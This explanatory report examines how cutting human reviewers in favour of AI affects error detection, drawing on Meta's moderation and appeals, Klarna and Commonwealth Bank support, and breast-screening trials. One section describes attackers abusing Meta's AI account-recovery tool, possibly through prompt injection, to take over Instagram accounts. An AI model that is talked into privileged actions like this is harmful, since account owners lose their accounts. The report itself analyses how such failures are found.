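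An average can hide results for smaller languages in the same way. In this invented example, reviewers are wrong 5% of the time in every language, and one group of small languages accounts for a twentieth of all decisions.

| Languages | Share of decisions | Reviewers' error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 95% | 5% | 3.9% |
| Small | 5% | 5% | 12.9% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 4.35% |

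An AI could make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall and still make more than two and a half times as many in small languages. Nothing published shows that this has happened at Meta, and AI may instead do better in small languages, because the company sometimes had very few human moderators for them. APC cites a finding by Article One, a consultancy Meta hired, that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala around the time of the anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018. A language model that reads Sinhala tolerably well could easily improve on that, but finding its errors would still require people who know Sinhala.

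A model's mistakes are also more likely to be correlated than those of human reviewers. A model that misunderstands a slang term will tend to misunderstand it in every post, whereas a thousand reviewers misread posts in different ways. One advantage is that a company that finds the fault can reverse all the affected decisions together, as Facebook seems to have done with many removals in 2020.

A second review by the same model adds little. If the error rate is 4.35%, as in the example, and everyone who is wrongly treated appeals, an equally accurate but independent reviewer would leave about 0.19% of the original decisions wrong. The same model, given the same evidence, could leave close to 4.35% wrong. An appeal to a person is therefore valuable even when people make more mistakes than the model, as long as they make different ones.

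Meta's 13% also seems to describe decisions before anyone corrects them. Suppose the company later corrects half of its mistakes. A 13% fall in the error rate then reduces lasting mistakes by 13%, but if the company also cuts the staff who handle appeals and the share corrected drops to 40%, lasting mistakes rise by about 4%. The break-even share is about 42.5%. The employees who spoke to the *Guardian* said that mistakes had become much harder to fix, so the share may well have fallen, but Meta has published no figure that would show whether it has.

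An increase in the number of decisions can also cancel the gain, as Naito warned, and here a rise of about 15% would be enough. Something similar happened in Meta's software engineering. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which draws on the Reuters investigation, AI agents helped to raise the number of code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure by 220% in a year. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose by 70%. If most of the incidents came from those changes, the average change had become less than half as likely to cause one, but Meta's engineers still had more incidents to deal with. Meta declined to comment on the data.

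### One ban, and who could reverse it

Athenia Rodney has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. To reach someone with the power to correct the mistake, she sent identity documents to the company, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, says that nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

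The same investigation also covers Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged their Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Meta never told her which post was at fault, Notebookcheck reports. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

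The Next Web describes both the ban and the refusal as automated, but Meta said in the same month that people make the final decision on such appeals. Either Meta did not follow its own policy in Hanson's case, or a person reviewed the ban and upheld it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so the promise of human review is hard to check in the cases where it matters most.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts that the *New York Times* raised. If so, the five cases are not evidence that the language models are inaccurate, and Meta could fairly cite them as a reason to want better software. But they still show how poorly the company corrected mistakes in 2026. Whichever program bans an account, the user needs a person to reconsider the decision, and replacing the program does not provide one.

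In 2025, before Meta announced the new systems, more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had suspended their accounts, in many cases after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* follows several of them. One, a 21-year-old from Texas whom it calls Lucia, lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. She appealed, and Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with the company's press office. Meta did not explain the ban, and nobody outside the company knows what software was responsible. Meta acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook Groups that June but denied any wider problem. The Art Newspaper (2026) says Meta attributed the Group bans to a "technical error".

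Human review did not always help. A former teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May 2025 and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the accusation. Meta restored the account at the end of July with an apology, and banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him. A Dutch shop owner got her accounts back after the BBC's questions, then lost her personal one again five minutes later. In both cases Meta seems to have reversed the ban without fixing its cause, so the same account set off the system again.

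These cases cannot give an error rate, because journalists pick accounts that look innocent from a very large number of bans. In July 2025, for example, Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images concerning children, many of them no doubt rightly. The cases do show how errors were corrected, and the pattern recurs elsewhere. In ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, the owner of a children's gym in California appealed without success after a similar accusation, then recovered his accounts with the help of a television station. A press office that forwards reporters' questions provides very little oversight, and most people cannot reach it.

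The appeals process was already failing before the layoffs. In January 2026, a researcher who had studied users told the Oversight Board (2026) that they called it "dysfunctional", and that some said the appeal button did nothing or led to a blank page. The layoffs may have made the problem worse, but they cannot explain all of it. In July, Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quoted Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that users with disabled accounts often could not appeal, or found the process opaque or impractical. Meta promised a response within two months. At the end of September, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that a Toronto woman had lost an account holding 20 years of memories and said she could reach only chatbots.

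Recorded account takedowns also rose. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, counted 210 on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase is hard to interpret because the group counts only the cases it hears about, and people may have become more likely to report them. The counts also do not separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones, or takedowns made by the older tools from those made by the newer ones.

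### TikTok's moderator cuts

TikTok has made similar cuts, with less public evidence about accuracy. In August 2025 it announced that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in the UK and Asia and rely more on AI. OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the company's claim that AI removes most harmful content and unions' warnings that the technology was not mature enough to keep users safe. The entry lists the event as a hazard because the coverage described risks, not actual harm. But nearly all of that coverage appeared on the day the news broke, too early for anyone to have seen an effect.

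TikTok's claim is also weaker than Meta's 13% figure, which at least compares the machine with the people it replaces. The share of removals that software makes doesn't measure how many of them are wrong or how much harmful material stays up. A company could raise that share by having fewer people remove posts.

According to RMIT, TikTok planned in July 2026 to eliminate 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore. The company cited new technology but also mentioned "business partnerships", which may mean giving some of the work to contractors. If so, people elsewhere may take over part of the checking done in Dublin, perhaps with less experience or less knowledge of European languages. Job losses at one site are therefore a poor measure of how much checking a platform has lost. Meta's own layoffs can understate the loss,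 because the company can lose thousands of reviewers employed by vendors without laying off any of its own staff.

### Reports under the Digital Services Act

Reports required by the European Union's Digital Services Act could supply some of the missing figures. At least twice a year, the largest platforms must report how many people moderate content in each official EU language and what qualifications those people have. They must also give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems for each language. The reports must include how many complaints the platforms received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed.

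A series of these reports could show whether the number of Portuguese-speaking moderators fell after March 2026, and whether the automated error rate in Portuguese rose or fell at the same time. This would be a better check on Meta's average than any single company-wide figure. It would not prove that one change caused the other, because the models, the rules and the material all change between reports.

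The Act does not prescribe one way to calculate error rates. A company can get a reasonable estimate by having people relabel a random sample of automated decisions. If it counts successful appeals instead, the result depends on how easy it is to appeal. For example, if 400 out of 10,000 removals are wrong and 200 of those are reversed on appeal, the apparent error rate is 2%. If a broken appeal button prevents half of those appeals, the rate falls to 1%, although the software has not improved. Neither method counts the harmful posts that the software left up.

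The number of moderators working in each language also doesn't measure oversight capacity, because it doesn't show how many decisions each moderator checks or how long a check takes. A Portuguese speaker may spend most of the day on posts from Brazil, leaving less time for posts from other countries. If the number of decisions doubles while the number of moderators stays the same, each decision can get only half as much attention.

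The Act also gives users rights that would have mattered to the Hansons in Portugal. A platform may not decide a complaint about a suspended account by automated means alone, and must have qualified staff supervise the decision. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. A dispute described in The Art Newspaper raises questions about how the Act's standards of redress and proportionality apply to the loss of a whole account. The reports count complaints and reversals, but they cannot show whether the person supervising a refusal read the case or simply approved the model's recommendation. The language figures include only the EU's official languages, so they would not cover moderation in Sinhala.

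## Customer service at Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Meta

Customer service errors can be harder to trace than wrongful account deletions, which leave a decision that someone can look up and reverse. A customer may get a wrong answer, close the chat and pay a fee they didn't owe, while the company's records show a short, successful conversation. Support agents are also often the first people in a company to hear that something else has broken, and some large companies have given much of the agents' work to AI.

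### What support agents notice

Suppose an update to a shop's payment system charges some customers twice. When the first customer calls, the agent assumes the customer has misread a bank statement. By the fourth call, the agent suspects the payment system and tells a team leader, who rings the engineers. This is incidental detection, because nobody assigned the agent to monitor payments. The Sydney nurses similarly found software faults while giving out drugs. Agents may also hesitate over a request that breaks no rule but seems odd, such as a request to change every detail on an account in a single call.

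An AI assistant may treat each conversation separately unless the company builds software to compare them. Such software could work better than human agents' memories, because it can search every transcript for a sudden rise in mentions of double charges, while each agent in a large call centre hears only a small share of the complaints. But someone has to set up the search, read the results and know which engineers to ring. Human agents can also report faults that nobody thought to search for.

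A company can count the customers who come back with the same problem, ask for a person or leave a bad rating. Customers who give up are harder to detect because they may do none of these things, and then they look the same in the records as customers whose problems were solved. In the invented example below, an assistant has 10,000 conversations a week and leaves 1,000 problems unsolved. The company then makes its support harder to reach.

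| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about new problems | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Problems left unsolved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers who ask again | 800 | 600 |
| Customers who give up | 200 | 400 |

The assistant solves no more problems than before, but twice as many customers give up, so repeat inquiries fall by a quarter and service appears to have improved. The company could find this out by asking a random sample of the customers who didn't come back whether their problem was solved. That takes staff, and the customers who have lost patience may be the least likely to reply.

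### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched a customer service assistant built with OpenAI in early 2024. According to Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All-In on AI*, the company claimed that the assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service conversations within a month and did the work of 700 agents. Fortune (2024) reported claims from the launch that the assistant made fewer errors than people, that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, and that the average conversation took two minutes instead of 11.

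The invented company above recorded a 25% drop in repeat inquiries without solving any more problems. Klarna's drop may well have been a real improvement. If asking again takes two minutes instead of 11, customers with an unsolved problem have less reason to give up, so we would expect more repeat inquiries from them. But the figure covers only the first weeks and doesn't show how many people left without an answer.

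Klarna's total headcount is only a rough guide to changes in its support staff. The company stopped hiring in 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left. It had about 4,200 employees when it launched the assistant, down from a peak of 5,000. Gizmodo reported that the number had fallen to 2,000 by 2024, but Fortune (2024) reported that August that 2,000 was a goal with no deadline. In February 2026 Klarna still had about 3,000 employees, 29% fewer than at the launch, according to Fortune (2026). These figures cover the whole company, including engineers and lawyers, but leave out many of the people who answered customers, because Klarna outsourced customer service, much as Meta did with moderation.

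In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had given too much weight to cost and said the result was "lower quality". That could mean wrong answers, or correct answers that left customers unsatisfied. His remark suggests that the favourable figures from the launch left something out, or that service had got worse since.

Siemiatkowski promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna planned to recruit remote agents, including students and people in rural areas, for what he called an "Uber type of setup". Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, relays a Business Insider report, based on accounts from three employees, that Klarna had also moved people from marketing, engineering, legal and other teams into customer service after telling them their roles were no longer a priority. Nobody outside the company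 knows how many people moved. By February 2026, Klarna was also recruiting part-time agents from its own customers. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, reports Siemiatkowski's claim that scores for how willing customers are to recommend Klarna had gone "through the roof".

The new agents may notice different things from the old ones. An engineer who moves to support knows the company's systems and may quickly recognise a fault in one of them. A customer who answers chats for a few hours a week knows what it is like to use the product, but hears fewer complaints than a full-time agent and so is less likely to spot a pattern.

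Klarna's rehiring was a partial correction, and Siemiatkowski said the many headlines calling it a reversal were wrong. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him as saying that the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million errands, and reports that Klarna's use of AI in customer service was accelerating. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) records that in November 2025 he said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. Some of that increase may come from customer growth, but Klarna would have reported a fall if it had given up on automation. CX Dive reported in February 2026 that the assistant answers easy questions, human help becomes a "VIP experience", and Klarna plans to rely less on outsourced agents in the long run.

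Klarna still intends to shrink, and Siemiatkowski expects it to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. He expects to do this without layoffs because about 20% of staff leave each year. If Klarna replaced nobody, it would fall below 2,000 in about two years, so it apparently expects to replace roughly half of those who leave. Attrition is kinder than layoffs, but it gives the company less control over whom it loses, and the people who leave may be the ones who know most about how things fail.

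Lower quality in customer service has not visibly hurt Klarna's business. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1.042 billion, up 27% on a year earlier, and adjusted operating income of $91 million, up from about $29 million. Revenue is a poor measure of support errors, though, because it comes from everyone who uses Klarna, and only some of them ever need help.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

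Klarna's chief executive announced the problem himself, but at Commonwealth Bank the staff whose jobs were at risk and their colleagues exposed it. The bank had introduced a bot to handle simple inquiries, and at the end of July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the bank justified the cut by saying that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

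Even if the figure of 2,000 calls a week was right, it looks too small to account for 45 jobs. It comes to 44 calls a week for each job, or about nine a day. If a call took 11 minutes, as the average Klarna conversation did before AI, 2,000 calls would take about 370 hours, the work of ten full-time people with no breaks. The bank's calls may have been much longer, or it may have expected the bot to take more of them later.

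Employees who answered the calls told their union, the Finance Sector Union, that the bank's claim was untrue. They said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. A few weeks after announcing the cuts, the bank withdrew them and apologised to the 45 employees.

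The union had an interest in saving the jobs, so its account calls for some caution. The two sides may also have been measuring different things. If a bank expects 52,000 calls in a week and gets 50,000, a manager can credit a bot with preventing 2,000 calls, even if the bank got only 48,000 in a week the month before. But staffing should depend on the number of calls that actually arrive, and overtime is good evidence that there were too few people to answer them. The bank's withdrawal also suggests that it could not defend its figure.

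Management misjudged what the bot had achieved, but this does not show that the bot gave wrong answers. Staff caught the error because they were still at work and could compare management's claim with their own shifts. If the bank had explained its reasons only after the 45 had left, the remaining staff could still have reported the overtime, but the bank would have had to hire people to undo the cut. The employees also had a union to collect their reports and a tribunal to hear the complaint. At a company with neither, the same reports might have reached only a team leader.

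Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, had worked at the bank for 25 years and had helped test the bot's responses. She had experience with both customers' problems and the bot's answers to them, which an organisation needs in a person who checks an AI. The bank reversed its decision within weeks, but she chose not to return.

### Meta's account-recovery failure

Meta had far fewer support agents to lose. It released its AI support assistant widely in March 2026 to make up for a long-standing lack of human help for people locked out of their accounts, according to Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*. Two years earlier, a group of state attorneys general had written to Meta about a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about stolen accounts (Dissent, 2024, *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*).

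AI seemed to be helping. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) claimed that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year, and that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada. The benefit to users could be modest or very large, because a relative rise of 30% could take the success rate from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%.

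For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, an AI-assisted recovery tool let strangers reset Instagram passwords because it did not properly check that the person asking owned the account. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, takes the start date of about 17 April from Meta's filing with Maine's attorney general. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. The attackers could not get into accounts protected by two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

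Meta told Maine that the failure had affected 20,225 people. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) draws on internal documents and gives a total of roughly 34,000 accounts, including 20,000 that the attackers breached, so the two figures are compatible. The attackers probably reset the passwords of the other 14,000 accounts but could not get in because of two-factor authentication.

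Even 20,225 may be too high. Meta explained its count in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there. It counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, lacked two-factor authentication and had probably been accessed by an intruder. It called the result an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek notes that the same applies to the national total. Isaac and Tan report that attackers changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts, which an owner recovering an account is unlikely to do. The number of accounts stolen was therefore probably between 3,500 and 20,225.

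#### How it came to light

Meta found the fault after hackers made it public. On the last weekend of May, they posted pro-Iranian messages on the Obama White House's dormant Instagram account and on the account of a senior US Space Force official. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for the attack were spreading on Telegram on 31 May. Meta disabled the tool that day and cancelled the outstanding reset links.

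Some outsiders had probably known for much longer. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. Isaac and Tan's article dates the hackers' discovery to May, although one of its photo captions also gives March. If March is right, either the hackers discussed the flaw for some weeks before using it, or Meta has not traced the earliest thefts. The defacements made the problem obvious. Hackers who only wanted to sell valuable usernames would have had good reason to keep quiet, and the flaw might then have lasted longer.

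Victims had trouble reporting the fault. CPO Magazine quotes a user who spent six hours trying to reach a person and got four broken links in a row from the support AI. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes. Many other victims complained on X and Reddit, where Meta's engineers would learn of the fault only if someone at the company read the posts.

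#### Meta's explanation

Meta wrote to Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path had caused the problem. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, also said that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. Security experts had told Reuters that attackers used prompt injection, which means they talked the chatbot into breaking its rules. But the experts spoke before Meta sent its letters, when the company was declining to give details, so Meta's account of the technical cause is probably better.

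If Meta is right, the incident is weak evidence about the reliability of language models, because a perfect model connected to the same faulty check could have sent the same resets. It is still very relevant to automation. Meta had let the tool take an action that could make people lose their accounts and had relied on a single check to prevent misuse. For six weeks, nobody at the company noticed that the check did not work. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls", a criticism that holds whichever component failed.

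#### Whether human agents would have noticed sooner

A person who resets passwords can see details of the account and may wonder why a stranger is asking about one that belongs to the White House. Even agents who suspected nothing would have limited the damage, because people work more slowly. Meta says its assistant typically responds in under five seconds, so a thief can make many more attempts than a human help desk would have time to answer.

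But people also fall for such requests. The cleaning products maker Clorox sued its contractor Cognizant over a break-in, alleging that help-desk staff had reset passwords for a hacker without verifying the caller's identity. Reuters' *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) includes Cognizant's reply that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably. Staff can also misuse their access. TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta had dismissed or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors in about a year over improper account takeovers, some of them allegedly for bribes.

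Agents handling password resets would also have had trouble seeing the pattern. Thirty-four thousand accounts in six weeks is about 750 a day. If 500 agents shared the work, each would have received one or two fraudulent requests a day, among many honest ones from people who had forgotten their passwords.

Agents who took the complaints would have had a better chance of noticing the fault. Up to about 450 people a day were losing their accounts. If one in ten had reached a team of ten agents, each agent would have heard four or five very similar stories a day from owners who had done nothing wrong. Somebody would probably have become suspicious within the first week or two, and the fault would have ended sooner if that person could reach the engineers. This is the strongest reason to think that human agents would have helped, but it assumes a team that Meta didn't have and that users had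 been requesting since long before the AI tool existed. Compared with the service Meta offered before 2026, the tool may not have made such faults much harder to detect.

Software could have caught the fault even sooner. The daily count of resets that broke the ownership rule should always be zero, so an alert on any other number might have exposed the fault on the first day. When Meta released the assistant in March, it described a related AI system that had stopped an account theft by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A human reviewer might have found each of these harmless on its own. Either that system did not cover these accounts or it failed to stop the thefts.

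Meta's layoffs began on 20 May, more than a month after the thefts started, so they don't explain how the thefts began. Earlier staff moves might have contributed. Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* reports a claim by the technology analyst Gergely Orosz that Instagram's trust and safety operations had changed substantially and that some employees had reportedly moved to AI projects. This is one analyst's account, and it does not show that any of those employees would have found the bug.

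Meta promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery systems. According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta paused one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords, and left all its other AI products running. Leaving them running is defensible if the bug affected only one route into the system, though Meta could not be sure of this until it finished the review.

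### How common such failures are

These three cases are well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had cut agents because of AI. Most kept about the same number of staff while serving more customers.

Gartner also forecasts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. In its own survey, that would be about 32 of the 321 organisations, or one in ten. The different titles will make the forecast hard to verify. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross adds that broader economic conditions also influenced most recent cuts. A company that cut staff because business was slow might rehire when business picks up, however well its AI worked, so even a correct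 forecast would not show that the cuts had let errors through.

Some companies have reduced their support staff without any known harm. Salesforce, which sells business software, put its own AI product, Agentforce, on its help site. It handled 2.6 million conversations in the first year and now resolves 63% of customers' questions, with roughly the same satisfaction scores as human agents. The support team shrank as people left or moved to other jobs in the company. Salesforce has a commercial interest in reporting good results because it sells Agentforce, and satisfaction scores can miss customers who gave up. Still, similar scores across so many conversations are decent evidence that most customers were no worse off.

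Salesforce also kept some of the expertise that Commonwealth Bank nearly lost. It doubled the team that evaluates the AI's answers and looked for the new members among its own support engineers, who knew the product and the questions customers ask about it. Assigned review does not fully replace what agents notice while helping customers, but these engineers are much better able than newcomers to recognise a plausible wrong answer. The supply of such people is limited, because Agentforce now answers most of the questions that support engineers used to learn from. The product will also keep changing, so later evaluators may need to spend some time answering customers themselves before they can judge the AI's answers equally well.

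## Breast screening with AI in place of one of two radiologists

Researchers can count errors much more completely in breast screening than in customer service. A breast cancer that screening missed is usually diagnosed within a few years and recorded in a cancer registry, while a customer who gives up after a wrong answer may leave no trace. Researchers have tested AI on images from hundreds of thousands of women, and the results are strong evidence that an organisation can sometimes cut human checks without letting more errors through.

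### Who is left to notice a miss

Most organised screening programmes in Europe use double reading, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* explains. Two radiologists each decide from a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel usually decides, which is called arbitration. Local rules vary, and in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) only some second readers can see the first reader's opinion.

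Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time for each cancer found. In the Swedish trial described below, radiologists working without AI made almost 110,000 readings to find 262 cancers, or about 420 readings per cancer.

An AI system scores how likely each set of images is to show cancer. Programmes can use the score in several ways, which differ in who could still notice a tumour in images that the AI scored low.

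| Role of the AI | Radiologists who read each woman's images | Who could notice a cancer the AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one reader | One, plus arbitration | The remaining reader |
| Chooses which images get a second reader | One or two | Usually one reader, who may know that the score was low |
| Clears low-risk images alone | None for those images | Nobody, until the woman has symptoms or her next screening |
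| Adds a read to double reading | Two, plus a review of what only the AI flagged | Both readers |

A radiologist who reads the same images as the AI protects the woman being screened and also helps reveal the AI's errors. If the radiologist wants to recall a woman whom the AI cleared, and a biopsy confirms cancer, the programme learns of the AI's error within weeks. When the AI clears images alone, the programme loses this way of discovering its errors.

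### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either ordinary double reading or screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Each examination that scored 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists, and almost all the others went to only one. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to turn on the AI's marks around suspicious areas only after reading the images themselves.

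The last row of the table shows the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The counts are calculated from the rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | Screening with AI | Double reading |
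|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and the programme found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The group with AI also had slightly fewer interval cancers, which suggests that fewer human checks don't always lead to more missed cancers.

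The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so. MASAI therefore shows that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure, but does not establish whether it was better.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Chance aside, most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, though a few might never have caused harm. Low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts are among the most likely to be harmless, and the trial found three of them in each group.

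MASAI compared AI-supported screening that used fewer readings with double reading without AI. No group had two radiologists read every image with the AI's help, so the trial cannot show that the second reader no longer helped. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* suggests that AI also helps when both readers stay. It covered 463,094 women in a German programme that kept double reading, where radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Removing the second reader in Sweden may have caused some cancers to be missed, but if so, AI helped find more than were missed. For the women, the new arrangement was at least as good as the old one, and it used far less of the radiologists' time.

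### Images that no radiologist reads

In a Spanish trial that went further, Elías-Cabot and colleagues had AI clear every examination it scored from 1 to 7 without any human reading, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls per 1,000 women. The extra detection came from ordinary mammograms. In tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

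In the trial, two radiologists also read every woman's images as usual. If the AI missed a visible tumour, they could still recall the woman, and the researchers could count the mistake. A programme that adopted the workflow to save time would drop these extra readings and lose this way of catching and counting the AI's mistakes.

If AI alone cleared the examinations it scored lowest, very few of the cancers that radiologists can see would be missed. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that in Norway, 1.8% of the cancers detected at screening were among the 70% of examinations that the AI scored lowest. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one cancer per 6,500 low-scoring examinations. A radiologist who read 5,000 of them a year would find less than one cancer a year on average, which is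 hard to justify as a use of a radiologist's time. But with cancers this rare, a small spot check of cleared images would probably not reveal that the AI had begun to miss more.

### The NHS evaluation of Google's system

In the largest NHS evaluation, Google's AI alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader alone, on old images from 115,973 women (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). The result is often summarised as a rise in detection, but neither figure includes the second reader or arbitration. The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months, so the AI's figure also includes cancers it flagged that nobody had diagnosed at the time. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers that double reading had missed.

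A second study tested the AI as part of a full workflow, on images from 45,602 women. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated cases in which the second opinion came from a radiologist or the AI. One radiologist and the AI did about as well as two radiologists, but not clearly better.

Arbitration removed part of the AI's advantage. The panels overruled correct AI recalls for 93 women with cancer. Most of these cancers were hard to see and were found later, as interval cancers or at the next screening. The panels also stopped many false alarms, so removing them would have led to more unnecessary recalls. But in those 93 cases human checking introduced the error, which counting the number of checks would not show.

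O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, reports that in the first study the AI would have cut the number of reads by 32%, from 288,616 to 195,983. Xi and Golden estimate 46% fewer reads for the full workflow, but only 36–44% less reading time, because arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that the AI and a radiologist also needed a third expert more often than two radiologists did. All these savings were calculated from past cases, and no screening service had yet reduced its readings.

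*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a smaller study in Aberdeen that used AI on current patients. All 10,889 women still had double reading, and radiologists looked again at any case that only the AI had flagged. These reviews covered 1,345 cases and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 from routine screening. The team then simulated dropping the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader agreed that an image was clear. With the extra reviews included, the programme could have found all 11 additional cancers and still saved up to 31% of its readings. The saving falls to 19% if three people decide each arbitration instead of one.

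### Danish and French simulations

In retrospective studies, researchers apply AI to old images whose outcomes are already known. They can cover many women cheaply this way, but they have to assume that the remaining readers would have behaved as they did before.

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, used 249,402 Danish examinations to compare replacing the first reader with AI and replacing the second. Each option roughly halved the number of readings. Replacing the first reader made no clear difference to accuracy. Replacing the second reader lowered the share of cancers found by 1.58 percentage points, or about 30 cancers in the sample. The second readers were more experienced and better at finding cancer, and the AI, used with the same threshold in both cases, did not fully make up for losing them.

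The best results came from letting the AI decide alone on the mammograms with the lowest and highest scores, while two radiologists read the half in between. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening finds, rose by 1.33 percentage points. But Danish guidelines do not allow a programme to replace both readers with AI.

All three options caught fewer of the cancers that radiologists had originally found and more of those that appeared later as interval cancers. The AI and the radiologists evidently make different mistakes, which helps explain why one radiologist with AI can match two radiologists.

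In France, the second reader checks only examinations that the first reader has called normal or benign, according to the study's registration on MedPath. Mesurolle and colleagues used 55,589 mammograms to test whether AI could choose which of these examinations needed the second reading (Murphy, *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*). Second readings had apparently led to 183 further recalls, and 12 of these women had cancer. The AI put 76.6% of the examinations in its low-risk group, including that of one of the 12 women with cancer.

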